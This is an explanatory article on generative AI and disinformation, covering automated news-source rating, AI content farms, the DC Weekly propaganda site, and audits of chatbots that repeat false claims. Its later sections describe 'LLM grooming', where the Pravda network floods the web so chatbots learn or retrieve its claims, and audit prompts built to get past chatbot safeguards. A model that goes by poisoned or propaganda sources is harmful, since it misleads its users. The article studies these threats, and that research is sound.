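# Generative AI, Disinformation and the Automated Rating of News Sources

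## Editorial control, misinformation and the idea of rating the source

Source reliability rating is a way to counter false news by scoring the outlets that publish stories instead of checking individual stories. A source reliability score is a number or label for how far readers can trust a news site to report accurately. Firms such as NewsGuard use trained human analysts to produce these scores. Researchers have tried to automate the work since at least 2018, lately with language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions.

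Language models are also part of the problem that the scores are meant to address. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, date this change to late 2022, when tools such as ChatGPT let anyone produce text from a short prompt within seconds. Some users deliberately ask for falsehoods, while others get them by accident because the models sometimes make things up. Farooq and de Vreese found 314 works on generative AI and false information published up to 2024, and only about 4% dealt mainly with AI as a remedy.

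Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of those who spread it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to deceive. Scholars define disinformation slightly differently. Farooq and de Vreese reserve the word for falsehoods created to mislead and cause harm, while *Breaking the News?* (Mattis and de Vreese, 2025) adopts a definition that also covers falsehoods from people who only want to make money. The wider definition is useful here because a website can invent stories purely for advertising income, with no political aim. In practice, raters can usually tell that a site publishes false or misleading information, but they can tell why it does so much less often.

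### What an editor does

Editorial control means that people decide what a publication prints, check it, correct its errors and take responsibility for it. Suppose a reader tells a local newspaper that the mayor has taken a bribe. An editor decides whether a reporter should spend a week on the tip, and most tips are dropped at this stage. If the reporter goes ahead, the editor will want documents or a second witness, and the mayor's response, before printing the story. If the paper gets a detail wrong, it publishes a correction under its own name. If the whole story turns out to be false, the mayor knows who is responsible and can sue them.

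Scholars call this work gatekeeping, because the editor decides what gets through to the public. Legal responsibility gives the editor a reason to take the other duties seriously. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, whoever has editorial control takes on editorial, and thus legal, responsibility for what appears.

European law on AI relies on the same idea. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if they publish it without human review or editorial control. Text that has had such review or control is exempt only if a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for the publication, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU*.

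### Why gatekeeping has weakened

Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* that anyone with a website, a blog or a social media account can act as a news medium. Professional newsrooms can no longer decide which stories reach the public. An editor can keep a story about the mayor out of one newspaper, but the person with the tip can put it online the same evening.

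Meanwhile, the income that paid for editing has mostly gone. American newspapers' advertising income fell from $49.4 billion in 2005 to $9.8 billion in 2022, the last year in Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023), before adjusting for inflation. Income from readers rose only from $10.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Moving online did not make up the difference. Digital advertising grew from 17% of newspapers' advertising income in 2011 to 48% in 2022 because print advertising collapsed. If the share that publicly traded companies report holds for the whole industry, digital advertising brought in about $4.6 billion in 2011 and about $4.7 billion in 2022.

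Advertisers now spend most of their money with technology companies rather than traditional media. According to WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026), Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, the three largest sellers of advertising outside China, control 57.6% of the market. No traditional media owner is among the world's ten largest sellers of advertising.

Newsrooms have shrunk accordingly. Northwestern University's Medill School counts American local news outlets every year, and the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) gives the latest figures. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed. About 5,400 remain, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004, and 238 counties have no local news source, 26 more than a year earlier. Fortune (2025), citing Medill's previous report, puts the number of people working at newspapers, including those who are not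 journalists, at 365,460 in 2005 and 91,550 two decades later. The blog reportearth, in *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, cites government statistics that show 85,700 newspaper jobs in December 2024 and a provisional 78,800 a year later.

For reporters alone, Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) gives 7.8 full-time-equivalent local journalists per 100,000 residents, down 81% from roughly 40 journalists in 2002. Every other count also shows a decline, but the exact percentage deserves less weight. Rebuild Local News campaigns for public support of local journalism, and its partner Muck Rack sells software to public relations departments. The two estimate the current figure from how often journalists publish, using a method they revised this year.

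None of these figures measures fact-checking itself, but the effect on it is easy to see. The Southern Illinoisan, a regional daily, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined, according to the Local News Initiative. A reporter there can still phone someone to confirm a fact, but would struggle to attend a county board meeting two hours away. These figures are American, but *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Italian press, also starts from the decline of traditional journalism and the difficulty of maintaining editorial control.

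### The claim, the article and the source

If editors no longer stop false stories before publication, someone has to deal with them afterwards. Burdisso and colleagues distinguish three levels at which to attempt this.

The smallest unit to check is a single claim, for example that a city has sold its waterworks. A fact-checker looks for evidence and publishes a verdict. This gives the most exact answer, but it is slow. In October 2023 Duke University's Reporters' Lab listed 419 active fact-checking sites around the world, and Burdisso and colleagues expect that claims will always outnumber the people available to check them. They also considered automatic claim-checking too inaccurate for real use, but they based this on a 2018 paper, and language models have changed so much since then that this part of their argument is out of date. The delay is harder to remove, because on the day of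 an event the evidence needed to settle a claim may not exist yet, whether a person or a machine is checking it.

At the next level up, a person or a program checks the whole article for signs of poor journalism, such as a headline that the text does not support. This is quicker because nobody has to establish the facts first. But a sober, well-organised article can still be entirely false, and a language model can easily be used to produce one.

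The third level is the source. The rater judges each outlet once and applies that judgement to everything it publishes, which makes the task far smaller. Burdisso and colleagues started with 103 million articles from four monthly collections of news pages and ended up with about 17,000 English-language news sites, which would be a large but conceivable number to rate.

### The premise of source rating and its weak points

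Source rating depends on a premise that Burdisso and colleagues state openly. False news may spread mainly through social media, but it still needs a website to host it in the first place. Somebody who knows the website therefore knows something about the story before anyone has checked it. (The premise is about written news. A faked video that its maker uploads straight to a social platform has no publisher to rate.)

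Suppose fact-checkers examined 100 typical stories from each of two news sites and found 2 false stories at the first and 40 at the second. If the sites carry on as before, a new story from the second is twenty times as likely to be false as one from the first, but it is still more likely to be true than false. A low reliability score is therefore a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that a particular story is false. Burdisso and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that the reliability of the source is the most important thing journalists consider when they verify information by hand.

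The premise has a weakness at each end of the scale. Good outlets make mistakes, and a high score can spread a mistake further than it would otherwise go. Language models add a new way for this to happen. Mattis and de Vreese reviewed research on AI in newsrooms and cite one study in which journalists published machine-generated articles with only very minor edits. A newspaper where this becomes routine could lose much of its editorial control while keeping its reputation and its score.

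New sites have the opposite trouble, since they have no record to judge. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. It matters because language models have made it cheap to set up a news site that no editor oversees, and because an operator with a bad score can start again under another name. Treating every unknown site as suspect would be unfair to honest newcomers, such as a newsroom opening in a county that has just lost its paper. The Local News Initiative counts some 300 new American local outlets over the past five years, most of them digital and 75 of them from the last year.

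The case for automating source ratings is that human raters have difficulty keeping up. According to Pratelli and colleagues, evaluating a single source takes months, from choosing and training the annotators to calculating the final score, and by then the outlet may have changed enough to need a new evaluation. Burdisso and colleagues similarly complain that existing rating services do not cover every site and are hard to keep current.

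### How researchers measure an automated score

Researchers evaluate an automated score by comparing it with reference labels, which are ratings that human experts have already given to the same outlets. They commonly use four measures of agreement.

Cohen's kappa applies when two raters sort outlets into categories. It takes the share of cases on which they agree and corrects it for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

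kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each call half of 100 outlets reliable, they would agree on about 50 by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters most when one category dominates. Two raters who each call 90 of the 100 outlets reliable would agree on about 82 by chance, so even 82% agreement gives a kappa of zero.

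Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two raters place the outlets. It runs from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. If experts rank five outlets and a program swaps only the top two, the correlation is 0.9. Burdisso and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 between their program's scores and those of journalists. The measure ignores the level of the scores, so a program that marks every outlet 30 points too low can still get a 1. That error is harmless for a ranking but serious for anyone who blocks all sites below a fixed score.

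Macro F1 measures how well a program assigns labels. For each label, precision is the share of the outlets given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the outlets deserving it that the program finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 10 of 100 outlets are unreliable and a program calls all 100 reliable, it is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is 0.95 for "reliable" and 0 for "unreliable", which gives a macro F1 of 0.47. Some papers multiply the figure by 100, as Burdisso and colleagues do in reporting 81.05.

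Mean absolute error is the average distance between the program's scores and the experts', so lower is better. If experts give three outlets 90, 60 and 20 points and the program gives them 80, 65 and 35, the errors are 10, 5 and 15 points, and their mean is 10. A program that scores every outlet 30 points too low has a mean absolute error of 30, so the measure does reflect that kind of mistake.

All four compare a program with people rather than with the truth. If the experts are harder on outlets of one political side than those outlets' accuracy warrants, a program that copies them will score very well and treat that side unfairly across thousands of sites. Correcting this bias would lower the program's measured accuracy. Going back to the experts for better labels would bring back the slow human work that automation was supposed to replace. Somebody would also still have to choose the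 experts, which gives governments and parties a reason to take an interest. It is therefore unclear whether the scoring of news sources can be automated, accurate and politically even-handed at once.

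## How language models enter the production of news and false news

Many of the sites that a rater might have to score now have no newsroom. Their owners use language models to fill the pages, usually to earn money from advertising and sometimes to spread propaganda for a state. Ordinary newspapers publish machine-written text too, mostly without telling their readers. This has clearly increased the amount of unedited news online. It is much less certain that it has changed what people read or believe, and some researchers think fears of such an effect are overblown.

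### Websites built for advertising

NewsGuard uses the term "AI content farm" for a site that uses a language model to reword articles from real news outlets. The operator gives the site a generic name, such as Daily Time Update, and can publish dozens or even hundreds of articles a day, which helps the site climb in search results. The site earns money from programmatic advertising, in which software places the ads and nobody at the advertiser chooses the site. O'Connor (2024) reports in *Watch Out*, a NewsGuard guide to these sites, that one of the firm's analysts built a content farm for only $100. At that price, a site needs very few readers to cover its cost.

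Content farms can earn advertising money from true stories as well as false ones, but nobody has a reason to check them. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies still appeared beside the story, according to NewsGuard (2026).

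NewsGuard first counted AI-generated news sites in April 2023 and found 49 in seven languages. Its analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce and that careless operators had left in their articles, according to *The rise of AI-generated news websites* from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The count reached 1,121 in November 2024 and 3,006 in March 2026, when the sites covered 16 languages. NewsGuard estimated then that the number was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

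That rate is uncertain because the count rose by an average of only about 118 sites a month between November 2024 and March 2026. Either growth had recently tripled or NewsGuard had become better at finding sites. Both are possible, because the firm published the figure when it launched a new detection system, which combines Pangram Labs software with checks by human analysts. NewsGuard also sells the resulting list, so it gains if the problem looks large. Even so, 3,006 is probably too low. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports on an investigator who has identified more than 15,000 in French alone. The gap suggests that the two counts use different definitions as well as different methods.

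NewsGuard's own definition has shifted. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the firm's running tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, sets four criteria: AI produces a substantial portion of the content, the site publishes it without significant human oversight, an average reader could take it for the work of journalists, and the site does not clearly disclose its use of AI. The announcement of the new detection system leaves out human oversight, although the tracker still listed it five days later. Human oversight is the criterion closest to editorial control and the hardest to establish from outside, because a detector that estimates whether a machine wrote a text cannot determine whether an editor checked it. None of the criteria requires the stories to be false, so 3,006 is not a count of false-news sites.

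New sites start without readers, so the company Brown Brothers Media bought publications that already had them. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how the company acquired sites known for subjects such as space travel, parenting or business, then published many thousands of AI-generated articles a month on them. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its network, a figure that outsiders cannot easily verify. It began deleting large amounts of material when the reporters asked questions. By the end of September 2026 it had stopped publishing, at least for the time being, according to their follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026).

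For source rating, a purchase like this is arguably worse than the launch of a new site with no record. The purchased site's good record no longer means anything, and its score stays misleading until somebody rates it again.

### DC Weekly before and after it adopted a language model

Content farms that run for advertising revenue can also supply state propaganda. CitizenWatchReport, another content farm, falsely claimed that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large social media accounts in the United States then spread it. Other sites serve a state from the start. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 content farms it has identified to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

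The most detailed evidence of what a language model changes in an influence operation comes from one site, DC Weekly. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence campaign. It looked like an American news site, but its journalists did not exist. It ran over a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

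*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site before and after its operators changed their method. Until September 2023 they copied articles word for word, largely from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. From 20 September the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories on Fox News or in Russian state media. One article from that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles contained leftover notes about the instructions, such as to take a cynical tone about NATO and the American government. The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

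Wack and colleagues downloaded almost everything the site had posted and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the change was 2.4 times that of the busier part of the earlier period. A comparison with the two months just before the change, when the site had slowed down, would have exaggerated the effect.

Over the eight months, DC Weekly averaged roughly 650 articles a week. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency, with a team of 400, published almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016. The comparison is rough because the agency's items included memes and tweets, and the number of people behind DC Weekly is unknown. The site was already productive before it used AI, because it copied articles.

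The range of subjects also grew. The researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that describes each article as a mixture of themes, here 28 of them. They then calculated the entropy of each mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i in the article. Entropy is 0 if an article has a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that a typical article mixed more topics but not that the site as a whole covered more. The change in sources is better evidence that the site broadened. An operator who copies word for word has to find articles that already have the right slant. With a language model, the operators could add slant to a neutral report from a mainstream outlet or translate a foreign-language report from Russian state media. Articles about guns and crime also became more common, even after the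 researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing American adults DC Weekly articles about the war in Ukraine. They picked ten articles at random from each period and analysed answers from 880 people, who rated on five-point scales how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but neither this difference nor the difference in the site's perceived credibility was statistically significant (P = 0.513 for credibility). These results make a large loss of quality unlikely, though a survey of this size can miss a small difference.

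The study has no comparison site that kept copying, so it cannot rule out that something else changed in September 2023, such as the number of staff. It also does not measure how many people read the site. But the campaign survived its exposure, and its operators quickly set up several similar sites.

DC Weekly also shows a problem with rating a site by sampling its articles. If 15 of the 22,889 articles contained an invented story, a rater who read 100 at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing at least one. The site's slant or fictional staff would reveal that it was untrustworthy sooner than checking its facts would.

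### Machine-written text in established newspapers

Established newspapers publish machine-written text under names that readers already trust. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and ran them through a detector from Pangram, whose technology NewsGuard also uses. The detector labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine writing, for a total of 9.1%.

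Small papers accounted for most of this. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of which were in Spanish. Rates were high for reports on weather, technology and health, and low for those on crime and war. They were above 15% at a few large owners and below 1% at others, which suggests that company policy matters at least as much as the technology.

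In the summer of 2025, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, but only 0.7% of their news articles. Guest contributors, such as politicians and executives, were much more likely to use AI than the papers' regular columnists.

These findings depend on Pangram's detector, and Pangram employees co-wrote the study. Two checks support using the detector here. It flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT was barely available. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 newspaper articles, and it flagged 17,059. A competing detector, GPTZero, agreed with it on 88% of a test set, with a kappa of 0.76. The label "mixed" is less informative, because it could mean anything from an article with one AI-polished paragraph to one that is mostly generated.

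Russell and colleagues then checked 200 articles by hand, 100 from each end of the detector's scale. They found at least one made-up or wrong claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates for events. Part of this difference may come from the newspapers themselves, since small papers with few editors use AI most. Whatever the cause, nobody caught the invented quotations before they were printed. Readers also had little chance of knowing that AI had been used. In a separate sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only 7 disclosed it. Of those newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use and 2 prohibited it.

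Mattis and de Vreese identify four risks in this development, and put the loss of editorial control first. Newsrooms use AI to find, write, check and distribute stories, and at each step a decision can pass from an editor to a system that the editor cannot inspect. For instance, if software picks out trending subjects, propagandists who promote a hashtag heavily enough may get it into the news. The second risk is lower quality, from the models' errors and the extra work of verifying material when more of what circulates is unreliable. The third is financial, because newspapers come to depend on technology companies that can raise prices, while chatbots take away visitors who used to arrive from search engines.

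The fourth is a loss of trust. Readers say they want to know when a newspaper uses AI, but they tend to trust an article less when it carries an AI label. An editor who discloses AI use may therefore lose readers to one who doesn't, which may help explain why only 7 of those 200 articles disclosed any.

Mattis and de Vreese stress that many of these risks are only beginning to materialise. Publishers can automate writing and keep editorial control. The German tabloid Express.de automates more than 5% of its stories, but people review every automated story before publication. Pangram might well flag those stories as machine-written. A reliability score that deducted points for all machine-written text would lower the rating of Express.de along with those of newspapers that check nothing.

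### Experiments on persuasion

The survey about DC Weekly builds on an experiment by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), published as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. They had a language model write alternatives to six English-language articles from covert campaigns that probably served Russia or Iran. According to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, 8,221 Americans took part. The generated articles were about as persuasive as the original propaganda, and Wack and colleagues regard their own result as confirmation from a real campaign.

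EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* summarises coverage of a June 2026 report by the research body IPIE, which drew on 24 randomised trials with over 33,000 participants. People often found false AI-generated text more credible than truthful information. Most of the trials used fixed passages, and chatbots that converse with people appeared more persuasive than such passages, so the report's estimates of the danger are probably too low.

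*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people on possible remedies. A misleading AI-written article influenced their reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to a machine. Warning people beforehand about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A correction afterwards reduced that influence, but only the warning and correction together removed it entirely.

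This raises doubts about source rating, which also relies on telling people about a source in advance. But the warning in these experiments was about AI text in general. A poor score for one named website is more specific and may work better.

Generated text may also persuade through repetition. People are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited this by posting one message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) examines a newer version, in which a language model rewords the message each time so the posts no longer look like copies.

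All these experiments are limited because the researchers make sure that participants see the text, which most people would never come across outside a survey. Farooq and de Vreese found that research on the effects of AI-generated falsehood consists mostly of experiments, with little validation in the field.

### The argument that the fears are overblown

The best-known sceptical argument centres on the difference between whether misinformation is persuasive and whether people read it. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) examines the three main reasons for alarm: that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, better and more personalised.

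Simon, Altay and Mercier think that more misinformation would matter only if people wanted more than they can already get, and that they don't. False stories were cheap to make before language models, and most went unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little misinformation even though it is free and easy to find. A small group consumes most of it, and these people differ from others in their distrust of institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access. People also can't pay attention to everything online, so a thousand more false articles may go unread.

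Higher-quality misinformation faces the same obstacle, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and wouldn't notice an improvement on sites they never visit. Its producers could already have made their work look more professional, but may have preferred it to look raw and authentic. AI can also improve honest journalism. The paper estimates that, because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation.

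A language model can tailor misinformation to each voter, but Simon, Altay and Mercier see the cost of reaching people, rather than of writing to them, as the bottleneck. They add that targeted political advertising has small effects at best, and that the models of 2023 had no information about the individuals they were supposed to persuade.

The paper limited its case in two ways. Most of its evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media. It also left aside the errors that AI might introduce into ordinary news, on the grounds that publishers would plausibly keep them under control, though it acknowledged that publishers might not.

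### How the sceptical case has held up

The assumption about publishers has held up poorly. Two years later, Russell and colleagues found errors in 41% of the machine-written articles they checked, and almost none of the newspapers they sampled had a public policy on AI. If most people read mainstream outlets, an error in a real newspaper reaches more readers than one on a content farm.

Sceptics have stronger evidence on elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen. There was still plenty of AI content. Farooq and de Vreese cite an analysis that found it in 80% of the 50 countries with national elections that year and described 69% of the cases as harmful. But the 80% figure counts countries with at least one case. It does not measure how many voters saw the material or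 whether any of them changed their minds.

Simon, Altay and Mercier expected AI to make misinformation easier to produce, so evidence of growing volume does not refute them. The count of 3,006 content farms and the 2.4-fold increase at DC Weekly both measure supply. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a 2025 report on several well-known influence operations, similarly describes operations that work faster and at larger scale but still produce low-quality content.

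Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) argue in *Industrialized Deception* that computing power, rather than human labour, now limits disinformation campaigns, because AI agents can write messages, watch how people react and adjust without human help. If agents can also run networks of accounts that pass the messages on, they would reduce the cost of distribution as well as of writing. This is a serious objection to the sceptics, but Loth and colleagues offer few measurements to support it. One of the systems they cite as evidence of the shift was built to investigate influence operations rather than conduct them.

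The case of DC Weekly supports a better reply to the sceptics, who treat each false article as one more item competing for attention. Its operators needed the site to look like a working newspaper when somebody followed a link to the story about the yachts, and most of its 22,889 articles could serve that purpose without being read. Politicians and other people with large followings then distributed the story. Reaching the public was still the difficult part, as the sceptics say, but text that cost little to produce made it easier to supply a source that people with large followings were willing to share.

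There is little information about audiences. Counts of content farms do not include their readers. Brown Brothers Media's 50 million monthly views would be substantial if true, but the figure comes from the company, and its sites carried lifestyle and business articles as well as news. The experiments show that generated propaganda can persuade people who read it, but not how often this happens. The situation outside wealthy democracies is also unclear. *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) studied Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey and found that political elites' use of AI for propaganda varied with local conditions.

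The biggest change since 2023 is in how people find news. According to a Pew survey summarised by EU DisinfoLab, 49% of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. A site that no one would visit directly can reach these people if a chatbot uses it to answer a question. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found this happening before the November midterm elections. Sites of unknown origin were posing as local news in important races for the House of Representatives. Google's products did not promote them, but ChatGPT used them in its answers.

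## How chatbots pick up and repeat unreliable sources

A false story can get into a chatbot's answer from the text the language model was trained on, or from a web page the chatbot fetches when someone asks a question, a step researchers call retrieval. Developers can use source ratings to exclude an unreliable page from retrieval at any time, but they can exclude it from the training text only before training starts.

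### Training text and retrieval

Developers train a language model on text published on the web up to a cut-off date. The model learns which words tend to follow which, rather than storing the pages as a library would, and in the process it picks up much of what the pages assert. It is most likely to pick up claims that many pages repeat and few contradict.

State media supply a lot of this text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds about 216,000 English-language articles from Russian state media and about 4,000 from Ukrainian state media. When the researchers sorted the facts in these articles into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 topics contained only facts from Russian outlets. Many of those topics may have nothing to do with the war, because Russia's English-language outlets cover world news while Ukraine's mostly write about Ukraine.

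There is some evidence that such imbalances affect answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in the journal Nature in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

Some developers already rate sources crudely before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed websites on blacklists of disinformation sources. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's.

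Retrieval is much faster than training, and a page published in the morning can shape an answer that afternoon. The chatbot turns the question into searches, ranks the results, picks a few pages and writes an answer from them, usually with links. Most of the tests below used chatbots with web access, so a false answer alone does not show whether the falsehood came from training or retrieval. If the answer links to a page containing the falsehood, retrieval is more likely.

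### From a fake video to a chatbot's answer

One false story in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard began as a video that impersonated the French magazine Le Point. The video claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Le Point never reported this. A network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media then spread the video.

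When the testers asked about the claim, Meta AI replied that it came from a 2025 report by Le Point and described what the magazine had supposedly found. The chatbot did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

This account no longer mentioned the pro-Russian sites and instead cited Le Point, a reputable magazine. A reader who looked up Le Point's reliability score would probably have believed the story more. A score can help here only if it applies to the pages the chatbot fetched, regardless of which source the answer names.

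Blocking an outlet's website may not keep its material out of chatbot answers if a third party republishes it. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state outlet RT, alongside verified reports, when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes. The link went to an Azerbaijani site that had reposted the article, so a filter that blocked only RT's own website would have missed it.

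### NewsGuard's audits

The best-known measurements of how often chatbots repeat false claims come from NewsGuard, which has audited the leading chatbots every month since 2024. For the August 2025 audit, its analysts tested ten chatbots on ten false claims, using three types of prompt per claim, which produced 30 answers from each chatbot (TechBriefly, 2025). A neutral prompt is a question about the claim, a leading prompt is worded as if the claim were true, and a malicious prompt is designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The analysts record whether the chatbot debunks the claim, repeats it or declines to respond each time.

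Chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the increase to web search. Without web search, chatbots often declined to discuss recent events, and in 2024 they declined 31% of prompts. By August 2025 they answered every prompt, partly from pages they should have ignored.

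In the same figures, the share of prompts that got a correct debunking also rose, from 51% to 65%, because refusals fell by more than false answers rose. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a falsehood. A falsehood is surely worse for someone asking about the news, and even among the prompts that chatbots answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%. NewsGuard's pessimistic reading is reasonable, but "nearly doubled" overstates how much the chatbots worsened.

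According to The Decoder, Inflection's model did worst, with false claims in 57% of answers, followed by Perplexity at 47% and ChatGPT and Meta AI at 40% each. Gemini had 17% and Claude 10%, but each chatbot gave only 30 answers, so the gap between these two is five false answers against three, which is too close to rank them. Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier, and its decline is too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

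These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users get false answers, because every prompt concerns a falsehood already in circulation and a third of the prompts are designed to trick the chatbot. The results also vary with the claims tested each month. NewsGuard (2025) reported a 40% fail rate for June 2025, when much of the news was developing quickly and false versions spread before accurate reports were available.

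On a 2026 page, NewsGuard still gives an average of 35% for the top 11 models, the same figure as in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about models released since then. The page also advertises a chatbot that NewsGuard sells as a remedy, which answers only from sites its analysts rate as generally reliable. NewsGuard picks the claims, writes the prompts, scores the answers and profits if competing chatbots look bad. Independent tests are therefore more valuable, though this doesn't make NewsGuard's figures wrong.

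### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin material, all of it republished from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network had 150 sites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard puts the network's 2025 output at 6.3 million articles, or about 17,000 a day, promoting 207 false claims.

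Few people read the Pravda network's sites. According to The Decoder, one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than at people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with a claim in the hope that language models will learn it or find it in a search. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers.

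The network's links have also appeared in places that people and chatbots are more likely to consult. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found them among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X.

### Is it manipulation or a lack of better sources?

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, instead attributes chatbots' citations of Pravda to data voids, which are subjects on which reputable sources have written little or nothing. If someone asks a chatbot about such a subject, the search returns whatever exists, which may be a Pravda article. On this view, the chatbot cites Pravda because it finds nothing better, and the millions of Pravda articles do little to explain the citations.

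Researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on one day in April 2025, from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard's report, three dealt with claims that major media had widely debunked, and five copied very specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as details about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each city, which produced 416 answers.

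Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, nearly all from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the link to support the claim. About a third of the others presented Pravda as one side in a set of conflicting reports, which was not harmless either.

The pattern of links is the main evidence for data voids. The five highly specific prompts produced 20 of the 34 links, and NewsGuard's five prompts produced 14. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all kinds of prompts.

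That last step is doubtful because grooming and data voids predict much the same pattern. Flooding the web with a claim should work first where there are the fewest competing sources, and producing 17,000 articles a day can make a publisher the only source on many obscure questions. The paper concedes that people can create data voids on purpose. It still shows that the danger was small for questions on which good reporting existed, and that NewsGuard's 33% depends heavily on the choice of questions and on the scoring. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though those answers flagged it as disinformation. But their own sample of 13 prompts is small, and running a prompt 32 times does not make the sample more representative.

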